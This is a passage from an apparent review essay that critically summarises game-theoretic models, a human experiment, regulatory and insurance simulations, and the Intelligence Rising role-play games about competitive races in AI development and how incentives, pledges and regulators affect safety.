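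Suppose instead that each of two unsafe developers can cause a disaster independently, and that either disaster ruins both. Each then keeps its earnings with probability (1 − *p*)², not 1 − *p*. The group's threshold falls to 1 − 1/√*s*, or 0.18 at a speed advantage of 1.5, and the threshold above which safety spreads falls to about 0.71. A technology with a disaster probability of 0.25 would move from the innovation zone, where Han and colleagues advise against regulation, into the dilemma zone. Two unsafe developers would each earn about 42 instead of 56, which is less than the 50 that two safe developers would each earn.

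Harm to outsiders shifts the zones further. If a disaster harms the public as much as it harms the developer, and the group's interest includes the public's losses, the group's threshold halves from 0.33 to 0.17. The developers' incentives do not change, so the dilemma zone grows by the whole difference. The finding that a dilemma zone exists is robust to these changes, but the advice to leave low-risk races alone is not, unless the harm falls only on developers.

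The innovation zone also depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers win the same half prize as two safe ones but finish in two thirds of the time, so their payoff per round is one and a half times as high. This measure makes sense if a developer can immediately start another equally valuable race. If developers care about their total winnings from a single race, taking risks together wins them the same prize with an added chance of losing it. The group's threshold then drops to zero, the innovation zone disappears, and safety spreads when the disaster probability is above 0.67, whatever the speed advantage.

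Imitation is also a simplification, because a hundred developers that repeatedly race one another and copy the winners resemble an industry with many products more than a handful of companies in one contest for a decisive lead. Han and colleagues list other omissions, including the possibilities that publicised unsafe conduct slows the whole field down and that a goal such as artificial general intelligence requires winning several races with different time scales.

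### The race played by people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played one race against another participant. The instructions described two companies competing for technological supremacy and did not mention AI.

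In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The round payoffs were the four market payoffs from the base model without detection. Players earned 1 each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

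Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player chose the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the player's group. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race.

The thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 do not apply to this game. In the laboratory, a race takes the same number of rounds however fast the players develop, and players care about their total payoffs, so speed brings no reward beyond the prize and the round payoffs. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that safety is better for the pair once the maximum risk exceeds 13.2 percent. Applying the base model's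 comparison in an evenly divided population to their payoffs gives safety the advantage above about 66 percent. With these thresholds, the three groups still fall into the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones, though the 10 percent group is only just inside the innovation zone.

Even so, a maximum risk of 60 percent creates a different game from a disaster probability of 0.6 in the base model, where a developer did better by being unsafe even against a safe rival. In the laboratory, a player facing an always-safe rival can expect about 49 points from always being unsafe, less than the 59 from being safe. Comparing only these two strategies, Fernández Domingos and Han find that mutual safety is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is above 51.5 percent and mutual risk-taking is one when it is below 92.1 percent, so both are equilibria at 60 and 90 percent.

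Players can do better than either strategy. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that choice wins the 100 points with a 10 percent risk of a setback, for an expected total of about 99 points. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, the expected total is about 103, so the maximum risk has little effect on the expected total from the most tempting move in the game.

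### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected more safe choices at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices.

The data supported neither. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent group. Chance alone would usually produce a difference of this size, and a large true effect is unlikely with groups of 105 and 136 players. Players' choice of gamble did not predict unsafe conduct either.

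This result fits poorly with the base model, whose zones depend on the variable that made no visible difference. It does not refute the model, because each participant played one race and could not copy successful strategies from other pairs. But it suggests that people entering an unfamiliar race do not already behave as the simulated population does after it has evolved.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after seeing the first results. Its members chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time, significantly more often than the other groups in simple comparisons. (A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages and the test statistics both support this one.) The comparison is shaky because the groups took part in different months and had different shares of South Africans, who made up 69 percent of the 10 percent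 group, 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The differences between the risk groups are no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns they had not committed to testing. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one. By one estimate, a player who would choose unsafe development half the time after the rival made a safe move would choose it about 70 percent of the time after the rival made an unsafe one.

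The strength of that link depends on the statistical method. The preregistered type of regression accounts for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout the race. With this method, the estimated effect of the rival's last move on players whose own last move was safe is less than half as large, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore reflect pairs in which both players tended to take risks anyway.

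The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind was associated with odds of an unsafe choice that were about a third higher. This result is barely statistically significant, and only in the regression that also accounts for the player's first-round choice. When a player's own last move was unsafe, the combined coefficients suggest the opposite pattern, with more unsafe choices by players who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting any of these associations as causal. They still suggest that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment kept competition the same in all three groups, so it could not measure the effect of reducing it.

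Pham and colleagues started their study of language models from the two-player version of the game, and found the models' policies more extreme and less varied than those of people.

### Fitting a model after a null result

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model of the laboratory game. They added a fourth strategy to the original three because many participants had done something similar to it. This strategy starts unsafe and then copies the rival. They simulated 10,000 races to estimate the average payoffs for pairings that involve a copying strategy.

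In this model, when imitation follows payoffs closely, unsafe conduct is nearly universal at low maximum risk, remains very common up to about 60 percent, then falls to almost nothing. At 90 percent, conditional safety is the only equilibrium. Conditional safety succeeds partly because of the rule that spares losers. A conditionally safe player who meets an unsafe one stays half a step behind, loses the race and so escapes the setback.

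The participants did not behave this way. They made unsafe choices about as often at 90 percent as at 60. To match their behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation much noisier. Their reference value for the intensity of selection was 2, at which a player almost certainly copies someone who earns 10 points more. The best fit combined a higher rate of random experiments with an intensity of 0.01, at which the probability of copying that person is 52.5 percent. With these settings, the model reproduces the small differences between the groups.

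The fit shows that the four strategies, plus a lot of noise, are enough to generate behaviour similar to the participants'. This is useful because the base model had no strategy that starts unsafe and then reciprocates. But the fit cannot show that participants used these strategies, or that imitation produced the result, since each participant played only once. It also cannot support the failed hypothesis about risk. The same data suggested the strategies, set the noise level and were used to judge the fit, so none were left for validation.

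The three group averages were also easy to match. A model in which everybody chooses unsafe development 58 percent of the time, whatever the risk, would miss them by at most 6 percentage points. A more demanding test would be to fix the noise at its fitted value and predict how people will play at a maximum risk of, say, 30 percent, before recruiting the players.

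## Simulated penalties, pledges, regulators and insurers

In the base model of Han and co-authors, developers in the dilemma zone end up unsafe even though they would all earn more if they were all safe. Researchers have since added fines, pledges and regulators to the model to see whether these change the outcome. The studies of penalties, pledges and networks mostly keep the earlier settings, including a speed advantage of 1.5 for unsafe developers, so the dilemma zone still covers disaster probabilities from 0.33 to 0.78.

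### Punishing unsafe developers and rewarding safe ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simulates developers that can punish one another. A punisher always takes safety precautions. If its rival skips them, the punisher slows the rival down from the next round on and loses some speed itself. A real company might punish a rival by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share research.

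In the simplest version, both sides lose the same amount of speed. The table shows what the paper's formulas give when a punisher races an unsafe developer.

| Speed each side loses | Outcome of the race | Punishers have the advantage when the disaster probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unsafe developer wins after about 67 rounds | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | Unsafe developer wins after about 132 rounds | 0.67 |
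| 1.125 | Unsafe developer wins after about 264 rounds | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | Neither finishes | 0.33 |

Harsh punishment works even though it slows the punisher as much as its target, because a safe developer would have lost to an unsafe one anyway. If both stop, only the unsafe developer loses a prize it would have won. Two punishers who meet each other still finish normally and split the prize.

The results in the two middle rows are less robust. In those cases the unsafe developer still wins, but later, so punishment works by lowering its earnings per round. If developers care about their total winnings from a race, the delay doesn't matter to them, and punishment makes a difference only if it takes the prize away.

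Punishment can also be too effective. Suppose it slows the punisher by 0.3 steps per round and the unsafe developer by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.7 steps per round and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the punisher wins the whole prize. Punishers therefore have the advantage over unsafe developers at any disaster probability, including those in the innovation zone. At a disaster probability of 0.1, two unsafe developers earn about 67 each per round and two safe ones earn 50 each, so an industry that becomes entirely safe earns about a quarter less. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. In their simulations, efficient punishment reduces risk-taking in the innovation zone but does not always eliminate it, because some safe developers never punish and unsafe ones can exploit them.

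"Over-regulation" here means a loss to developers. Some of the punishment it describes could still benefit society, because the innovation zone shrinks when harm to the public is counted.

Rewards work differently. A rewarder is always safe and speeds up safe rivals at a cost to its own speed, for example by lending them staff or sharing knowledge. Rewarders have the advantage over unsafe developers when the disaster probability is above

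1 − (1 + *gain* − *cost*) / (3*s*),

where *gain* is the speed the rival gains, *cost* is the speed the rewarder gives up and *s* is the speed advantage of unsafe developers. With a gain of 3 and a cost of 1.5, this threshold is 0.44. However, a rewarder that helps a safe rival who gives nothing back loses the race to it, so rewarders remain rare. They matter mainly as a stepping stone, because they can displace unsafe developers before ordinary safe developers displace them.

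In the dilemma zone, punishment reduces unsafe conduct at least as well as reward does, unless rewards are large and the recipient gains much more than the giver loses. In the innovation zone, rewards do not reduce risk-taking. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

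This advice depends on the model's assumption that only safe developers can slow a competitor. The model also assumes that they always know when a rival has been unsafe. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a company might slow a competitor for selfish reasons, for instance with a cyberattack. If unsafe developers could retaliate, punishing them would harm the punisher more than the model assumes.

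### Pledges with penalties

Punishing all unsafe conduct can suppress useful innovation. Regulators could avoid this if they knew which zone a technology was in, but they rarely know early in its development. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a system in which developers choose whether to risk punishment. Before a race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, accepting a slightly lower payoff each round. The agreement takes effect only if both developers offer, and only a developer that breaks an agreement can be punished.

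Each developer follows one of five strategies. Two types of developer refuse to commit, one openly unsafe and the other safe anyway. The other three offer to commit. Cheats are always unsafe, punishers keep the agreement and slow down cheats, and free-riders keep it but never punish. Punishers and free-riders skip safety precautions when a rival won't commit.

The simulated population mostly adopts the conduct that earns developers the most in each zone. Openly unsafe developers prevail when the disaster probability is low, punishers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe developers who make no agreement at higher probabilities. Han and colleagues get similar results when an outside institution, such as the European Union, does the punishing. Halving the institution's penalty leaves more unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone.

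The penalty deters cheats but doesn't affect developers that refuse to commit. Punishers deter refusal by being unsafe towards anyone who refuses. At a disaster probability of 0.6, two punishers who commit to each other earn 50 each per round. An openly unsafe developer earns 60 against a rival that is always safe, but only 30 against a punisher, because the punisher skips precautions too and they split the prize. Leaving aside the cost of committing, punishers have the advantage over openly unsafe developers when 50 is more than 75(1 − *p*), where *p* is the disaster probability. This is true when *p* is above 0.33, the same threshold above which safety is better for developers as a group. If punishers stayed safe when a rival refused, the threshold for their advantage would rise back to 0.78.

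So the result depends on a threat to act unsafely. Han and colleagues tried a variant in which some committers stay safe without an agreement, and found similar levels of safety. But punishers in that variant still carry out the threat. The threat is tolerable in this model because a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. If a disaster could harm everyone, a company that carried out the threat would add to the danger its pledge was meant to reduce.

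Cheats survive in some simulations where punishing them slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheat's public reputation could be more effective. They also expect legal contracts to make pledges binding, without the extensive legal arrangements that a windfall clause would need.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once promised to pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company writes and revises itself. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over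 a competitor.

The case is most relevant to the assumption that a pledge is binding. In the model, developers that commit stay committed for the whole race, and breaking the agreement slows them down. Anthropic could rewrite its promise in the middle of the race, and no rival or institution could slow its development in response. Strictly speaking, Anthropic withdrew the promise rather than breaking it, and the model doesn't include withdrawal.

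The promise also lacked a partner, the model's other essential feature. It did not depend on a rival's promise to pause, so the closest of the five strategies is to make no agreement but be safe anyway. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, this strategy loses out to others because an unsafe rival takes the whole prize. The model therefore suggests that a promise like Anthropic's would come under pressure. The revision doesn't contradict the finding that binding agreements between rivals can work, but it counts against assuming that a company's published policy is such an agreement.

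The only penalty Anthropic might have faced was damage to its reputation, and any damage it expected was not enough to stop the revision. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). But this is one decision by one company, and its managers may also have changed their minds about the risks or about what a pause would achieve.

The reported condition about a lead is closer to the 2013 race model than to the pledge model, because in the race model the leader's caution also depends on how far ahead it is. A pledge with that condition protects least in a close race.

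### Acting on well-connected developers

In the models described so far, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues simulated up to 1,024 developers on networks, where each developer races against and copies only its neighbours.

On a square grid, where every developer has four neighbours, the results barely differ from those of the base model. In scale-free networks, most developers have a few links and a small number, called hubs, have very many. On these networks, safe conduct in a short race survives at much lower disaster probabilities, though part of the dilemma zone remains. The effect is stronger when a developer's neighbours are also linked to one another.

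Hubs matter because a developer's success is the sum of its earnings from all its races. With a disaster probability of 0.5, a safe hub with 30 safe neighbours earns 30 × 50 = 1,500 per round. An unsafe neighbour with four links can earn at most 4 × 75 = 300, so it will almost certainly copy the hub when it compares their earnings. An unsafe hub with 30 safe neighbours earns 2,250 at first, but once they copy it, its earnings fall to 1,125, less than the safe hub earns.

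Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers always act safely, whatever they earned, starting with those with the most links. In the dilemma zone of a short race, unsafe conduct fell sharply as they converted the hubs, fell somewhat further as they converted the best-connected of the remaining developers, and then levelled off. In the innovation zone it fell more gradually, so converting a few hubs did little to reduce risk-taking there.

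A long race is much more sensitive, and converting the largest hub alone, 0.1 percent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone act safely. That is useful if safety is in the group's interest, but when disaster is unlikely it suppresses risks that developers as a group would profit from. Without intervention, unequal networks sometimes allow unsafe conduct to persist in long races where safety would be better for the group.

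Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could focus on a well-connected minority of developers and that unequal networks reduce the need for regulation. Both conclusions depend on how the model measures success. When they divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, as if every link had a cost, the results were almost the same as in equal populations. A regulator would therefore need to know whether smaller companies copy large ones because of their total profits or their returns on each project.

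The networks resemble a broad industry of suppliers and specialised companies more than the contest between the leading AI laboratories. When a few laboratories all compete with one another, there is no majority of poorly connected companies for a hub to lead. The simulation also assumes that certain hubs always stay safe. In a real market, someone would have to force or pay them to do so while unsafe rivals took their prizes.

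### Regulators and users who also choose

In the models described above, punishers and institutions always do their job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) instead models regulators as a population with its own interests, alongside developers and users. Users decide whether to trust and use an AI system, developers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. Members of each population copy peers who are doing better.

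A user gains from a safe system and gains less, or loses, from an unsafe one. A developer earns money when someone uses its product, but pays a penalty if the product is unsafe and the regulator enforces the rules. A regulator receives funding when people use AI, whether or not it enforces anything. Enforcement has a fixed cost, *c*, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further *v*. If *x* is the share of users who trust AI and *y* is the share of developers who are safe, then enforcing the rules changes a regulator's average payoff by

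−*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*.

In this model, regulators never gain from enforcing the rules properly, so they learn to cut corners. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety, however large the official penalty is, because nobody imposes it. Users keep using unsafe AI if they still gain from it and abandon it if it harms them. Raising fines alone would fail in this model because the fine is not part of the regulator's payoff.

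One remedy is to pay regulators a reward, *R*, for each unsafe developer they catch among those whose products people use. The change in payoff becomes

−*c* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*R* − *v*).

If *c* and *v* are 1, *R* is 5 and all users trust AI, enforcement benefits regulators only while more than a quarter of developers are unsafe. As developers become safer, regulators catch fewer unsafe ones, earn fewer rewards and return to lax enforcement. Alalawi and colleagues therefore find that rewards produce some safe development and some trust, provided the AI system is not too risky for users.

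*Both eyes open*, a 2023 paper by Bova and co-authors, examines markets in which AI companies buy oversight from private regulators and governments pay those regulators according to their performance. It warns against paying only for violations caught, which it calls a bounty incentive. It recommends a "vigilant" incentive instead, under which the government pays regulators unless it finds that they missed unsafe conduct they should have detected. A regulator whose clients are all safe then keeps its income, but the government needs some independent way to discover what the regulator missed.

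Alalawi and colleagues' other remedy relies on users, who learn each regulator's reputation and refuse to use AI overseen by a bad one. A lax regulator then loses its funding. If funding is 4, *c* is 1 and all developers are already safe, a regulator does better by enforcing the rules whenever more than a quarter of users are willing to trust AI under a good regulator. Unlike a reward for catching offenders, this incentive doesn't fade as developers become safer. Alalawi and colleagues find it leads to effective regulation, safe AI and trust, as long as enforcement is not too expensive.

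Their equations also imply that if hardly any users trust AI under any regulator, a regulator that starts enforcing the rules gains almost no funding and still pays the cost. Regulators therefore stay lax, and users keep staying away. The remedy works best where some trust already exists, and it requires users to know which regulators enforce the rules. That is more plausible for competing auditors with public track records than for a single national agency, whose users cannot choose another.

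*Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust in an AI system as checking it less often, so trust can vary by degree. In its model, developers adapt to how closely users watch them. If users stop checking altogether, developers learn to shift more and more risk onto users. Occasional checks can prevent this, so it is important to keep checking easy. A government that measured its success by how much the public trusted AI could therefore make the public less safe.

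### Replacing the formulas with language models

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had LLM agents play the users, developers and regulators. The agents chose their moves in response to prompts instead of copying whoever earned more. Using LLMs made it easy to repeat the game with the same players and to give them different personalities.

The LLM agents refused to trust or to cooperate more often than the formula-driven players did. Rewards for regulators still helped when users trusted AI unconditionally, but conditional trust, the more promising remedy in Alalawi and colleagues' model, could make cooperation worse. The amount of trust also varied with the language model.

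A possible explanation is the trap described above, in which cautious users deprive regulators of funding, regulators stop enforcing the rules, and the users' caution proves justified. But the agents might also have reacted to the wording of the prompts, as the LLM agents in Pham and colleagues' race experiment reacted to the answer format.

Buscemi and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about how people would respond to regulation. They are more directly relevant to a future in which companies or regulators let language models make such decisions. They also show that the success of conditional trust depends on how players make decisions, even when the incentives stay the same.

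### Insurance for companies that use AI

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, studied companies that use AI rather than those that build it. Their simulation has 300 firms in 11 sectors, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a backstop insurer for firms that need cover but can't find a suitable private policy. It runs for 300 simulated days, with a round of decisions every three days.

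A small language model, Qwen3-8B, decides whether each firm adopts AI, renews its contract, buys insurance or stops using AI, and bargains over prices. Fixed formulas produce the insurers' initial quotes and settle claims. To generate realistic failures, Yuan and colleagues had an AI agent perform 68,058 office tasks, such as editing records and cleaning up files, in an isolated workspace. A program checked the results for mistakes and converted them into financial losses.

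They ran the market with and without insurance, using the same firms and task failures in both cases, and repeated the comparison with three random starting points. The table gives the averages at the end of the 300 days.

| Outcome | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 74.97% | 84.38% |
| Bankrupt firms | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Total capital (100 at the start) | 101.85 | 103.86 |

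The share of AI users was higher in the insured market in all three comparisons, by 5.9, 13.4 and 8.9 percentage points. Without insurance, 13 of 900 simulated firms went bankrupt, compared with 4 of 900 in the insured market.

Some of the increase in adoption is built into the program's rules. A firm adopts AI only if the language model's score for adoption exceeds a threshold, and the program lowers that threshold when insurance is available. Without insurance, the program also gives 20 percent less weight to what firms learn from neighbours that already use AI. The fall in bankruptcies depends on another rule that favours insurance, under which insurers pay valid claims before the program checks whether a firm has run out of money.

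Insurance did not make the AI systems safer, and total losses seem to have risen. Without insurance, firms suffered $4.64 million in losses serious enough to claim for. With insurance, they received $4.70 million in claims and bore another $3.08 million in losses themselves. If those two amounts make up all the serious losses, as seems likely from the accounting rules, the total was about $7.8 million. A rise in losses is plausible because the share of firms using AI, averaged over the whole simulation, was 26 to 30 percentage points higher with insurance. Total capital still grew because the assumed productivity gains from using AI outweighed the extra losses.

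Yuan and colleagues put more work into validation than most modellers of AI governance, but several of their tests only confirm that the program follows its own rules. One checks that firms see three of the four vendors, the number the program shows them. Other tests compare the results with outside evidence. Adoption follows the S-shaped curve familiar from other technologies, digital businesses adopt earlier, and larger firms tend to adopt more, in line with European statistics. These comparisons support the direction of the patterns but do not establish the size of insurance's effect.

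As a check, Yuan and colleagues replaced the language model, Qwen3-8B, with explicit rules for firms' decisions and bargaining. In the insured market, 75.8 percent of these rule-based firms use AI and an average of 4.67 go bankrupt, which is close to the results for language-model firms without any insurance. Only 41 percent of the rule-based firms have insurance, compared with 82 percent of the firms run by the language model. The check covers only the insured market, so it can't show how much insurance helps rule-based firms. But it suggests that much of the benefit of insurance depends on how readily Qwen3-8B buys it, and the study did not test another language model.

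They also varied the price of insurance, the severity of losses and five other features of the market, using one of the three starting points. Insurance raised adoption in all 14 variations, by between 3.9 and 12.6 percentage points, and never increased bankruptcies. When insurance was expensive, the number of bankruptcies was the same with and without it.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation leaves out several standard problems of insurance. In it, insured firms do not become careless, and insurers neither demand safer practices nor dispute claims. The program also never makes one vendor's system fail at many firms at once. This last omission matters especially for AI, because many firms may depend on the same model, and a single fault could produce more claims than the insurers can pay.

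## Intelligence Rising: 43 role-play games of an AI race

In the role-play game Intelligence Rising, people play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Unlike simulated developers and regulators, which can do only what their program allows, the players can attempt almost anything, and a facilitator decides the outcome.

Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), began the project after joining a three-person AI role-play in Oxford in 2017 that, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". In the early games, players picked their own roles and had almost no fixed rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reviews more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. By then the three researchers had started to add set teams, resources and research rules,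 and they built an online version during the pandemic. The main evidence about the game comes from 43 later sessions, almost 200 hours of play, that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

### How the game works

Most games have four teams, which play the United States, China and two companies, typically one American (Alphabet or Microsoft) and one Chinese (Tencent or Baidu). A team usually has two or three players. Each turn represents two years and lasts about half an hour. A game has four to six turns, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the introductory slides for players. With briefing and discussion, a session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

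Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, plus a stock of AI talent that represents its research capacity. Each turn, it chooses two policy actions, such as passing a law, hacking a rival or proposing a treaty, and describes them in its own words. At least one must be public. It also assigns all of its talent to research or to products, openly or in secret. Teams can negotiate first, but they commit to their moves without seeing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. The limit of two actions forces players to set priorities, because a government that uses both to try to win the next election has none left for AI policy.

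Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which technologies a team must develop before it can start on others. In the online version, one branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New products and capabilities benefit the team that develops them but also create problems such as disinformation. If nobody deals with these problems, they lower a shared score for global stability.

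A team wins if it safely develops radically transformative AI, or if one of its four scores stays at least 3 points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if a team develops radically transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. A dice roll usually decides whether the safety measures were sufficient.

### One turn, as an illustration

The following turn is invented, but it uses cards and dice rules from the slides. A die succeeds on a 5 or a 6, and for simplicity a project or action needs only one success.

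Alphabet has three units of talent and openly assigns all of them to a technology called General Language Model. For its public action, it promises to share safety research with the American government. For its secret action, it tries to hire away Tencent's best researchers. China publicly invests in chip factories and secretly uses its cyber power to copy Alphabet's work. The United States offers more visas to AI researchers, and Tencent funds university scholarships.

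The facilitator rolls one die for each unit of talent. Alphabet's three dice give it a 70 percent chance of at least one success. They come up 2, 3 and 5, so Alphabet gets its language model and another unit of talent. It can now develop a product that earns money or an automated propaganda tool that adds to its soft power.

The facilitator allows two dice for China's cyberattack, which gives it a 56 percent chance of success. Another facilitator might have allowed four, for an 80 percent chance. The two dice come up 1 and 4, and the attack fails. The facilitator then decides whether anyone noticed. If Alphabet's engineers traced the intrusion to Beijing, the next turn opens with a diplomatic crisis, and any talks on AI safety are at risk. If they saw nothing, only China learns that the attack failed, and the talks can go ahead.

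### How the facilitators drew their conclusions

The study of the 43 games by Gruetzemacher and colleagues appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Futures* in 2025. Its data are the judgements of the three facilitators. Avin had run 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, some of them together. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had run none and led a structured elicitation, a set procedure for drawing out expert judgement. He gave each facilitator the surviving notes on their own games. Each then separately listed the lessons that decision-makers should hear, the recurring storylines and how running the game had changed their own views. Finally, they sorted the answers into groups together.

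The procedure makes the facilitators' recall somewhat more systematic, but it cannot replace records, and facilitators had filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. The form asked them to rate the prominence of eleven themes, including espionage and agreements between states, but the study gives no tally of those ratings. It reports that things happened in "most games", "quite a few games" or "a few games", so a reader often can't tell whether a pattern appeared in 10 games or 30. Dramatic games, such as those with a nuclear exchange, are also easier to remember than dull ones.

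Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators' agreement is not independent, because the facilitators regularly swapped lessons over the four years. They add that the three are similar in age, gender and academic background, and that the same three designed the game, ran it, supplied the data and wrote the paper.

The players were also unusual. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this expertise made the play more realistic. It may also have led players to act out the race they already expected.

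### What tended to happen

Teams usually formed blocs along national lines. Players representing China and its technology company spent most of their turns at the same table without being told to. American companies also tended to side with their own government, but they bargained for favourable treatment and often acted without its knowledge. Late in the game, China frequently nationalised its company, while the United States was more likely to partner with one of its own.

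Part of that difference came from the facilitators' rulings. When an American government team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator required it to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or a challenge in court. The checks are sensible, but they make the greater difficulty of nationalisation in the United States an assumption of the games rather than a finding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that China had more success in working towards safe AI, largely because its companies were easier to nationalise, but that conclusion depends on the same rulings.

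Theft was among the most common events in the games. Governments, and less often companies, stole algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers a trained AI system uses to turn inputs into outputs. The bloc that led in research was often behind in cyber power, and players who had spent hours building a lead could lose it on the last turn because they had neglected security. The 2013 race model can't represent theft, because each team's capability is fixed and no rival can take it. The games expose this omission, and the exact number of games that theft decided matters little for that purpose.

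Companies spent a good deal of time telling governments how important AI safety was, but in their own research they usually put capability first. They tried to get governments to pay for safety work, and hurried to fill the gaps in it as the end of the game approached. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

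The study's most striking result is that teams never waited. It is more trustworthy than most of the others because "never" is easier to remember correctly than "often". It is also surprising, since many of these players already worried about AI. However, a team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance of winning, and players whose gamble fails still go home safely, whereas a real board of directors would have to live with the consequences. The result therefore shows how strongly a race can tempt people who know the danger, but not how often real companies would give in.

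Often more than one team reached radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, for example, two would both be safe 64 percent of the time, and three would all be safe 51 percent.

The rules make such near-ties more likely. A turn covers two years, so a company that would have led by 20 months in reality can finish level with its rival in the game. The facilitator may also announce a key breakthrough as an independent discovery, which makes it available to several teams at once. The danger of several systems arriving together is real enough to plan for, but the game provides little evidence of how likely it is.

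In quite a few games, the losing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. The attacks included cyber operations, conventional war and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. This slowed AI development without stopping it. Fighting never improved the ending, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to rush.

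The games left the facilitators much more worried about war. They think a state that is behind may see its rival's AI as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking before the rival can use it. They therefore now think a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees the losing side's independence. They also grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if Western states kept their autonomy. The argument that fear could lead to war is plausible whatever happened in the games, but how often players acted on that fear is a poor guide to how often real states would, because the win conditions leave the runner-up with little to lose.

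### Agreements and good endings

Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. They were most likely when players recognised the scale of the problem early, built trust over several turns and signed treaties with strong verification. Pausing before anyone developed the most advanced systems also helped, because it left time to check their safety, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution may be less realistic. Even when players kept to an agreement, the game usually ended with a dice roll, because the designers did not want to assume that the technical problem of making AI safe had been solved.

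Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. After such a deal, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it was complying or cheating. Cheating was harder when players had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated anyway. Being asked may have encouraged some teams to cheat, but the pattern fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which restraint is hard to sustain when a firm can hide its progress.

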